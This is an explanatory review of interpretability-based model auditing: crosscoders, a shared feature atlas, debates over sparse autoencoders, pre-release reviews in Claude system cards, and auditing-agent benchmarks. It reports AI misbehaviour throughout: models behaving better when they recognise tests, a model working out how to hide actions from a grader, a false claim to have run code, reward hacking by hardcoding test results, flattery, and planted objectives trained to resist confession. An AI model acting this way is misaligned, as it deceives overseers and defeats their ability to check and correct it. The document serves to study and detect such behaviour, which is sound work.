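If training creates a new direction in a model's activations, a dictionary made beforehand may have no feature for it. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary from both models. Each feature $j$ has a single score $f_j(x)$ on a text $x$, but a separate direction in each model. For a base model and the chat model that developers made from it, the reconstructions are

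$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its direction in the base model should shrink to zero. The usual measure of this is

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

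A value of 1 means the feature appears to exist only in the chat model, and 0.5 means both models use it equally.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this measure can be badly wrong. The original crosscoder keeps scores sparse by adding a penalty for each feature:

$$f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

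The penalty creates two kinds of false difference. One is complete shrinkage, which affects concepts that matter in both models but less in the base model. Setting such a concept's base direction to zero reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error, so the concept looks new even though the base model already had it.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features, one for each model, that are active on the same texts. The penalty on these two features is $f\|d^{\text{base}}\| + f\|d^{\text{chat}}\|$, which equals the penalty on a single shared feature, $f(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|)$. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared version, and an auditor may see one concept that seems to have vanished and another that seems to have emerged.

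To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of a supposedly new feature would best fit the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

They divided this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 indicates a real difference, and a ratio near 1 means the feature is equally present in both models. Computing the ratio separately for the reconstruction and for its error distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the original crosscoder classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed these checks.

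A crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, largely fixed the problem. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest scores across a batch of texts and doesn't penalise the lengths of the directions. Because the number of active features is limited, duplicates also take up places that other features could use. Most of the features this crosscoder identified as exclusive to the chat model were in fact specific to it, including features for false statements by the user and for several reasons to refuse a request.

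The corrected map was still incomplete. Minder and colleagues added crosscoder features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers on the result, and measured how closely the resulting predictions matched the chat model's own. Over full responses, adding all the features closed only 59% of the gap. The part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the difference in behaviour as the features did.

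Small changes from narrow training are especially easy to lose, because a crosscoder reduces its error more by reconstructing common features. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve some features for differences and add a term for how well they predict the change. If $a$ and $b$ are activations from the original and retrained models, and $z_\Delta$ contains the scores of the reserved features, this term is

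$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|(b - a) - (W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}})\, z_\Delta\right\|^2$$

The researchers tested ten models with planted behaviours, such as a false belief about baking temperatures or a liking for cats learned from sequences of numbers. Their method found a relevant feature in all ten models, while the older crosscoders found one in at most six. It ranked features by the relative lengths of their directions, so the ranking needed no prompts that elicited the behaviour. When they compared a model with an identical copy, no feature stood out.

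This is fairly strong evidence that such a comparison can point to an unknown change. However, of the top three features the researchers tested for each model, usually only the highest-ranked one affected behaviour. They also knew which behaviour to expect. Separately, they asked a language model to infer the planted behaviour from example texts and steered answers, without telling it the subject. The language model did about as well with this method as with an older one that uses no dictionary, except on the liking for cats, where the older method did better.

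Crosscoders can also compare unrelated models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B. They had expected ideological differences, but they also found an unexpected feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter sandwich.

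Jiralerspong and Bricken did discover the copyright feature, by filtering features by their labels and then steering them, but they report that most features listed as exclusive to one model did not reflect a meaningful difference. The results also varied between training runs. For the Llama and Qwen pair, the Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American one appeared in four, and narrower features on subjects such as Taiwan appeared in two or three.

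### A dictionary shared by a panel

An outside auditor may not have an earlier version of a model, and would have to train a new crosscoder for every pair of models. Wu and Che instead train one dictionary, their reference feature atlas, on a panel of models and reuse it for each new model.

Let $h_i(x)$ be the activation of panel model $i$ on a token $x$. An encoder $E_A$ combines the activations of all $k$ panel models into one list of feature scores, and a separate matrix $D_i$ reconstructs each model's activation from those scores:

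$$z_A = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\big(E_A(h_1, \dots, h_k)\big), \qquad \hat{h}_i = D_i z_A$$

Training minimises the share of each model's variation that the reconstruction misses, added up over the panel:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atlas}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\|h_i - D_i z_A\|^2}{\|h_i - \bar{h}_i\|^2}$$

To add a new model, the auditor freezes the atlas and runs the panel and the new model on the same ordinary text. The auditor then fits a single matrix $D_\star$ so that $D_\star z_A$ comes as close as possible to the new model's activation $h_\star$. The length of each column of $D_\star$ shows how strongly the new model uses a feature that researchers have already labelled, and the auditor can compare it with the length of the corresponding column for each of the other models.

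The auditor then trains a second sparse autoencoder on whatever the atlas fails to reconstruct:

$$r_\star = h_\star - D_\star z_A, \qquad z_B = \mathrm{BatchTopK}(E_B r_\star), \qquad \hat{r}_\star = D_B z_B$$

The scores $z_A$ come entirely from the panel, so this leftover part should contain anything that only the new model represents. It also contains ordinary reconstruction error.

Wu and Che used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, each with 65,536 features. On ordinary text, the first atlas missed 59% of the variation in Mistral, and the second missed 73% in Qwen. But the atlases also missed between 31% and 53% for the models they were trained on, so much of the missed variation is probably not unusual.

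### Three planted objectives

To test the method, Wu and Che gave Mistral and Qwen three hidden objectives, one at a time, using LoRA, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small set of extra weights. The first objective was to promote a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. The second was to argue for epicycles, the small circles that ancient astronomers used to explain planetary motion. The third was to insert advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion.

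For each objective, the researchers wrote prompts that led the altered model to express it and similar prompts that didn't. They trained the leftover dictionary on activations from both sets of answers, then ranked its features by how much more active they were when the model expressed the objective. They ran the test with three random seeds for each model, and a feature for the planted objective ranked first every time. In the dessert case, the texts that activated the top features most strongly included "Assistant: Consider Lunaria Mousse".

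On Mistral, Wu and Che compared this with a sparse autoencoder trained on the altered model alone and with a crosscoder trained on both the altered model and Llama.

| Method | Average rank of the planted feature | Median activation ratio, objective to control | Training for each new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary of the altered model | 12 | 9.7 | 400 million tokens |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 9 | 10.7 | 400 million tokens |
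| Atlas and leftover dictionary | 1 | 8.5 | 52,622 tokens and 360 transcripts |

Once someone has built the atlas, the atlas method takes much less work for each new model. The difference in rank matters less, because an auditor can easily read a dozen labels. By activation ratio, the atlas method's top six features separated the two sets of answers no more sharply than the other methods' top six.

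The researchers then subtracted a combination of the six most relevant directions while the models wrote. All answers expressed the objective without this intervention, 59% did at strength 14, and none did at strength 16. The features therefore affect the behaviour, but Wu and Che warn that the intervention can make answers generic, and a model that writes only vague answers would also stop advertising mousse. The control answers never expressed the objectives even without the intervention, so their score of zero doesn't rule out this kind of damage.

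The most serious weakness is that the ranking compares prompts that make the model promote Lunaria Mousse with other prompts, so an auditor must already know which prompts do this. Someone who has those prompts can learn about the objective by reading a few of the model's answers. The test therefore shows that the method can locate the internal features behind a known behaviour, but not that it can discover the behaviour. By contrast, Marks and colleagues (2025) and the AuditBench benchmark test auditors who don't know the objective.

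The comparison with the other methods also favours the atlas. Its leftover dictionary had 4,096 features and was trained only on the prompts and answers in the test. In the one case where Wu and Che give the count, about 59% of the training tokens came from transcripts with the dessert promotion. A dictionary trained on such text would almost certainly learn features for mousse. The other dictionaries were trained on 400 million tokens, in which the objective was presumably much rarer. A fairer comparison would train an ordinary dictionary of the same size on the same few hundred transcripts, without first subtracting the atlas reconstruction.

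A test of discovery would involve training the leftover dictionary on ordinary text and ranking its features without prompts that elicit the objective. Wu and Che trained such dictionaries for the original Mistral and Qwen. These had 2,939 and 6,723 active features, so subtracting what the panel shares still leaves far too many to inspect without some idea of what to look for. Statistical tests such as Enkhbayar's knockoffs could remove chance associations between features and a behaviour, but only after the auditor has chosen the behaviour.

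Another problem is that a fault shared by the whole panel looks normal. If all four models flatter their users, the atlas will learn to reconstruct the activations involved, and flattery in a fifth model will not stand out. Models from different developers can easily share faults because they learn from much of the same web text. Comparing a model with its earlier version has the same limitation, since a fault present in both versions will not show up as a difference.

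### Political framing in Qwen

Wu and Che also used the atlas to examine the original Qwen2.5, with no planted objective. They first measured how much a model's next-word predictions changed when they replaced its activations with the atlas reconstruction. Qwen's predictions changed about seven times as much when Qwen was left out of the panel as when it was included. The atlas could therefore represent Qwen, but the other four models did not provide the features needed to do so.

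They then compared Qwen's activations on 96 political transcripts and 96 neutral ones about institutions. The leftover dictionary contained a group of features for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order ahead of individual rights. Suppressing these features reduced refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. On another set, it reduced the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. Performance hardly changed on 100 prompts about subjects such as mathematics and recipes.

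This shows that the features influence Qwen's political answers, but not that Qwen is more authoritarian than other models. The researchers chose prompts on which Qwen always refused or always used the law-and-order framing, and an automatic rule scored the answers. The controls contained no politics, so the intervention might have changed all kinds of political answers.

The result also depends on the panel. Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 all come from Western developers, and Wu and Che note that a panel with more similar models might absorb the same features, which would then no longer look unusual. When the researchers left out Mistral instead, its leftover dictionary also contained political features, including ones for refusing protest permits in the name of public order.

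The crosscoder study supports the idea that Qwen models represent some political subjects differently, although it used a newer version of Qwen. It also shows why the choice of reference model matters, since an auditor will notice a Communist Party feature in Qwen if they take Llama as normal, but American exceptionalism in Llama if they take Qwen as normal.

### Are sparse autoencoders worth using?

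All these maps depend on sparse autoencoders or closely related methods, and researchers disagree about how useful these methods are. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionary features could detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks the detector had not seen. They mainly compared the features with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, using weights learned from labelled examples.

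The probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single dictionary feature fit even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features fit them well, but did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing these results and similar ones from other groups.

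Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that such tests start with a known concept. If an auditor can say what to look for and has examples of it, a probe is a sensible choice. They argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified, such as what makes readers click on a headline. This matters for audits because a probe can't list faults that the auditor hasn't thought of.

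The DeepMind study offers some support for this reply. The researchers quickly learned from the dictionary features that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have used this spurious correlation, so they removed it. They still favour sparse autoencoders for exploring mysterious failures, although they think they could have found the formatting problem in other ways.

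But the distinction between known and unknown concepts doesn't explain all the negative results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, report that simple methods without a dictionary achieved similar results on discovery tasks: identifying spurious correlations and poor-quality data. For an audit, a dictionary needs to reveal something that simpler methods miss, and it apparently did not do so on these tasks.

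Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison between pairs of models in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They gave both models in a pair 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model described differences between the answers and summarised the common ones. The other method passed the answers through a separate reader model and compared how often its dictionary features were active. Both methods detected that one retrained model gave risky financial advice. Only the method without a dictionary showed that its answers were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

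Neither method found the fault planted in another model, which was an assumption that its users were women. The researchers later checked the model's answers and found that it had never stated this assumption, so an external-embedding map of the answers could not reveal it. A map of the model's own activations might have done so. This possibility is the strongest reason to use such a map, but Kempf and colleagues did not test it.

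There is also evidence that dictionaries miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of sparse autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three of them, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones.

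The researchers also trained partly random dictionaries on real language models. In one version, every direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These dictionaries scored about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well people or models could interpret the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using them to edit the model's behaviour. Readable labels and successful steering are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has captured the model's main concepts. The result doesn't show that ordinary dictionaries are random, because the constraint still left the directions some room to learn.

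Wu and Che's atlas and the corrected crosscoders both use BatchTopK. Real activations may be easier to decompose than the artificial ones, and training on text that contains a behaviour makes its features more common. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective doesn't know which text to choose. If the objective appears in one conversation in 10,000, the dictionary may never learn a feature for it.

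## Use in real reviews before release

A military organisation that buys an image classifier may know little about its training data, so analysts go through the model's mistakes by hand to look for patterns. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research institute TNO tried to speed this up with an external-embedding map. They tested their method on photographs of dogs and then on images of military vehicles.

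### Dogs and military vehicles

The method builds on Domino, but it doesn't use the model's errors to form the groups.

1. Run the audited classifier on the test images and record which ones it gets right.
2. Compute an embedding of each image with a version of CLIP.
3. Subtract the average embedding of the image's class.
4. Use UMAP to reduce the results to ten dimensions, then cluster them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and leaves images outside them unassigned.
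5. Show ten images from each cluster to a language model, GPT-5 mini, and ask for up to five words about what they have in common.

The third step assumes that an image's embedding is roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for its surroundings:

$$e_{\text{image}} \approx e_{\text{class}} + e_{\text{surroundings}}$$

If a class appears in many different places, the surroundings average out, so subtracting the class average leaves mostly the surroundings. This worked for the dog photographs, which grouped strongly by breed before the subtraction but were mixed across breeds afterwards.

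The clusters don't depend on errors, so they contain successes as well as failures. This avoids the problem with the giraffes behind fences, where a method collected only the failures.

The dog classifier was right on 90% of 887 test photographs. The method found nine clusters, including these:

| Description, shortened | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Centred subject, cluttered backgrounds, blur | 14 | 71% |
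| Puppies, varied backgrounds | 77 | 87% |
| Indoor, lying, furniture | 52 | 87% |
| Standing, handler present, cluttered background | 42 | 93% |
| Snow, occluded, low contrast | 35 | 94% |
| Grass, outdoor | 53 | 96% |
| Not in any cluster | 469 | 91% |

The photographs not assigned to any cluster made up 53% of the test set and accounted for about half of the classifier's errors. An analyst who looked only at the clusters would miss those errors.

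Alblas and colleagues conclude from the worst cluster that the model struggles with cluttered, blurry photographs. It was right on 10 of the 14, which is too few to support this conclusion. The ends of an exact 95% interval for the true accuracy $p$ are the solutions of

$$\sum_{k=10}^{14}\binom{14}{k}p^k(1-p)^{14-k}=0.025 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{14}{k}p^k(1-p)^{14-k}=0.025$$

The first equation gives the accuracy at which 10 or more correct answers would be rare, and the second gives the accuracy at which 10 or fewer would be rare. The solutions are about 42% and 92%, so the true accuracy for this cluster could equal the 90% average.

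The researchers also had nine chances to find a bad cluster. A classifier that is 90% accurate on every kind of photograph would get 10 or fewer right out of 14 about 4.4% of the time. With nine clusters, the chance of at least one result this unlikely is about one in three. The accuracies of the other eight clusters are also compatible with 90%, including the apparently good results on snow and grass.

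An analyst could settle the question by collecting more photographs that match the description. If the classifier were right on 71 out of 100, the interval would be about 61% to 80%, well below the average. But collecting the right photographs would be difficult because this cluster's description also includes "varied lighting" and "similar poses", which could fit many photographs.

The researchers added to the problem by asking GPT-5 mini for similarities that might make a classifier fail, so its answers list plausible difficulties even when the classifier does well. For example, "cluttered background" also appears in the description of a cluster with 93% accuracy. The researchers checked the leading words of most descriptions by eye, and these fitted between 79% and 100% of the images. That check shows whether a description fits the images, but not whether it explains the errors.

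Alblas and colleagues then corrupted each test photograph with snow, rain, motion blur, vertical black bars or a blacked-out section, at one of four strengths. The classifier's accuracy fell to 38%. The method sorted all the photographs into three clusters. One contained the photographs with snow or rain, another those with blur or blacked-out sections, and the third only those with black bars. The strength of the corruption did not affect which cluster a photograph fell into.

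GPT-5 mini described most of this correctly, with phrases such as "noise-overlay" and "vertical occlusion". It also labelled one cluster "indoor", which didn't fit the images consistently. An analyst would have learned roughly what was wrong with the photographs, but might not have realised that blur and missing sections were separate problems.

An audit would usually be harder than this test. Every photograph in the test was corrupted, so the result doesn't show whether the map would isolate a corruption that affects 2% of images. The clusters also came to reflect the corruptions, and earlier groups such as puppies no longer had their own. Because the method groups images by how CLIP represents them, it would have produced the same three clusters for a classifier that worked well despite rain and blur.

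The first military test used 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. The audited classifier was the CLIP model that also supplied the embeddings, so this was an own-model map. Its six clusters mostly matched the source videos. In one cluster of 57 pictures, the classifier was right only 44% of the time, compared with 79% to 100% in the others.

That failure was real and large, but the cluster corresponded almost entirely to the second video, on which accuracy was 45%. Anyone who compared accuracy between videos would have found the failure without a map. The second video was also poor quality, which GPT-5 mini's description ("silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting") left out.

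Adding two more collections of military pictures brought the total to 2,197 and produced 22 clusters, most of which contained pictures from a single collection. Many of the descriptions repeated terms such as "small" and "low resolution", so they did little to help an analyst tell the clusters apart.

Subtracting the class average may have worked less well here because the military pictures show less varied surroundings. If every picture of one vehicle shows it on a snowy road, the class average includes the snow, and the subtraction removes the snow along with the vehicle. CLIP may also represent military vehicles poorly because its training data included few of them. The experiments don't separate these explanations. Alblas and colleagues suggest subtracting the average for each video instead, which might reveal differences within a video.

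They conclude that the method isn't ready to automate validation but could help analysts work faster. They did not give analysts the map and measure how long the work took or how many faults the analysts found.

### Features that grew during training

Language model developers describe their checks in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) includes what the company believed was the first review of a leading language model's internals before release. The review included a population-wide comparison that did not start from a list of suspected concepts.

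Anthropic compared an early version of the model with the final one, both from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one version and checked that it reconstructed the activations of other versions about equally well. They then ran the early and final versions on several sets of text and ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average activation had increased. Unlike a crosscoder, an autoencoder trained on one version could miss a concept that the model learned only later.

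The researchers chose the texts in advance. Several sets contained scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, such as a chance to delete incriminating files before an inspection. Others contained ordinary documents and chat questions for comparison.

On the temptation scenarios, several of the features whose activations increased most were about things that are not real. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of the four sets, and features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also appeared in the top ten. On one set, Anthropic measured the activations only on the prompts, so the features there could not simply have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. Activations on ordinary documents hardly changed.

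Someone still had to recognise which features mattered, because the same top-ten list included features for word fragments, JavaScript code and colons in data files. The researchers already suspected that the model was recognising tests, because it had begun to say more often that it was being tested, and the feature comparison strengthened that suspicion.

A second comparison used only the models' output scores. Let $\ell$ be the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the final model and an older one:

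$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{final}} - \ell_{\text{older}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the final model, and larger values push its answers further from the older model's. The amplified model more often remarked on being tested, and often did so earlier in its response. This method requires both models' output scores but no dictionary or feature labels.

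To find out whether recognising tests affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed 14 directions in the model's activations, one at a time. Ten were dictionary features, and the other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. On 100 temptation prompts, the unaltered model never misbehaved, and it remarked in over 80% of cases that it was being tested. Suppressing some directions left the misbehaviour rate at zero, and the largest increase was to 8% to 9%. Suppressing ten random features produced no misbehaviour.

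This is fairly good evidence that the model's good behaviour on these prompts depended partly on recognising them as tests. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of them without suppression, so Sonnet 4.5 still did at least as well. On a test of research sabotage, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. Suppression had no effect on a test involving financial crimes.

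The labels are also consistent with another explanation, that suppressing "fake or suspicious content" might make a model less alert to wrongdoing as well as to tests, since a story about deleting audit evidence contains real signs of fraud. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might mix test recognition with ethical behaviour, although it considers this less likely. The features also predicted ordinary behaviour poorly. In 1,000 responses from the earlier version, without suppression, they identified misbehaviour only slightly better than chance when the model had not mentioned a test.

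Anthropic released the model and called for more realistic tests. The review had given Anthropic a reason to trust its behavioural results less, but also some evidence that the model's improvement over Sonnet 4 was not entirely due to recognising tests. The review found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed most. Anthropic says these experiments were "far from airtight".

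### Searches for chosen concepts

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described large-scale monitoring of the model's activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a model for successful actions. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of that part of the system card, the monitoring used features for concepts such as deception and test recognition. This method covers many inputs but can detect only the concepts chosen for it.

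Some findings concerned behaviour that the model's written reasoning did not reveal. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a training episode with internal signs that the model was working out how to hide its actions from the grader. Failure First's *Mythos system card analysis* reports internal evidence that, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, the model considered whether it was being tested.

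IST notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic initially withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes this to the model's ability to find security flaws in widely used software.

Anthropic again suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representations of being tested, a concept chosen in advance. Deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models, and AllThings.How reports that Anthropic released the model without fully resolving this finding.

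In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour, but said the trend should be watched closely.

### From features to written explanations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes using a natural language autoencoder instead of ranking features. The autoencoder takes the activation at one token and produces a written explanation of it. Another Claude model compared these explanations with the transcript, looking for places where they differed from what the model under review had written or went beyond its visible behaviour.

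Claude then clustered the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. The patterns included leaving out an important warning, treating a conversation as a graded exercise, and acting as if the user had approved something they hadn't. The reviewing model could describe patterns that nobody had specified, so this search was more open than one for a fixed list of concepts.

Behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, and all the activations came from an early version of the model. The method could therefore help explain known suspicious cases, but could not reveal a hidden fault in transcripts that looked normal. The sample would also be a poor basis for estimating how often a pattern occurs in use.

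In one example, the model wrote a new computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that one version won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The written explanation of its activations included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". This suggests that the model represented the claim as false while making it, which could help a developer decide how to fix the problem. But an auditor could have detected the false claim from the conversation alone, since it included no tool for running code.

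In another example, a simulated user had become heavily dependent on the model for emotional support. The model handled the conversations well, but the explanations of its activations described the conversations as a graded exercise, even though nothing in them mentioned grading. The method added something that the visible responses did not show, but the explanations are themselves a model's output and could be wrong.

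Anthropic judged that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment problem. The same card raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but it does so because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to real outside systems. Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts, first about 141,000 and later roughly 481 million.

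### Counting test recognition across an audit

The card for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, reports how often internal analysis of transcripts from the automated behavioural audit found particular states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scoring rules. A reviewing model with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for test recognition meant that internal evidence connected this recognition to a specific choice Mythos 5.2 made.

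| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

This is a comparison across a population of transcripts, but the category was chosen in advance. The scores also don't show whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. The model might have refused a harmful request anyway, or it might have behaved well only because it recognised the test. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect. The suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 had provided such an estimate, at least for some tests.

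Anthropic kept its rating of misalignment risk at "low", and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

In an outside test after the release, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, sometimes adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The result comes from one artificial task and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that a safety test could make Fable 5.2 look better behaved than it is in use.

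Reviews like these also rely heavily on Claude models to judge other Claude models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* warns that agreement between evaluators from the same family may reflect shared assumptions. If the reviewing model classifies a behaviour as normal, it may omit it from its list of patterns, and the people who read that list would not see it.

Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasts Anthropic's 150-page system card for that model with Google's 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, which described its tests briefly and gave no results for many of them. OpenAI studied the "toxic persona" feature in an experiment on deliberately altered models, not in a pre-release review. Anthropic conducted all the reviews from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5.2 on its own models.

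## Maps and behavioural tests compared on the same faults

Anthropic examined its models' internals and tested their behaviour, so its reviews don't show whether behavioural tests alone would have found as much. Other researchers have compared the two approaches more directly, by giving auditors different tools for the same model or by using both approaches to search for weaknesses in one model.

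### Test suites, guided searches and auditing agents

The oldest kind of behavioural test is a fixed set of inputs with known right answers. Most benchmarks work this way, but they usually report only average accuracy. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed ideas from software testing to make such tests more specific. Their tool, CheckList, gives testers a grid of language abilities to work through. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its three types of test, which a tester could apply to a film-review classifier as follows:

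- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases, such as checking that "the acting was not good" counts as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing an actor's name.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, such as adding "I fell asleep" to a favourable review.

In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found nearly three times as many bugs as those without it. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier also found new bugs in a model it had already tested extensively.

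A guided search looks for new inputs instead of using a fixed set. In AdaVision, the tool that Gao and colleagues built for image models, the user types a description such as "stop sign" and the tool retrieves matching pictures from a collection of 5 billion. The user marks some of the model's answers as right or wrong. The next search combines the description with the failures found so far:

$$q = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}\, q_{\text{fail}} + \frac{\sin(\lambda\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}\, q_{\text{text}}$$

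Here $q_{\text{fail}}$ is a blend of the CLIP embeddings of a few earlier pictures, mostly failures, $q_{\text{text}}$ is the embedding of the description, and $\alpha$ is the angle between them. The tool picks $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1. When $\lambda$ is near 0, the search returns pictures that resemble the failures, and when it is near 1, the search returns pictures that match the description. A language model, GPT-3, generates more descriptions to try. AdaVision uses the same kind of embedding as an external map, but to find new pictures rather than group existing ones.

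An auditing agent is a language model that sends prompts to the audited model, uses the replies to identify possible faults, and tests for them with further prompts. Petri, for example, turns short written instructions into long conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective, which was to please reward models (the automatic graders used in training) even where their supposed tastes differed from what users wanted. One of these tastes was for chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to admit the objective, then asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

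The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The successful teams found the model's objective through sparse autoencoder features, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal it.

The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, and the fourth had neither, so this result doesn't show that looking inside the model made the difference, though it is often cited as support for doing so. The training data included documents describing the reward models' supposed preferences, so a team could find strong clues by searching the text, without examining activations. Separating the two effects would require giving one team only the weights and another only the data. Four teams are also too few to rule out differences in skill, and people who already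 know the answer can't repeat the game.

### The same search on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with an agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include always flattering the user, cheating on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers.

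They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method trained the models to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most tests it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. The auditor ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

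With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools also used only the model's outputs. In each, another language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs, and the agent received all the results at once. Success rose to 58.0% when the inputs were fragments of plain text for the model to continue, 53.2% when the model had to write the user's next message, and 51.6% when the model's answer had to begin with chosen words. These tools need more than an ordinary chat window, so an outside auditor may still depend on the developer for access.

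Tools that used the model's internals did less well. On models trained on documents with the milder concealment, the agent averaged 46.9% across the five internal tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment, the internal tools made almost no difference. On models with the stronger concealment, the agent scored 3 to 4 percentage points lower with internal tools than without them. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

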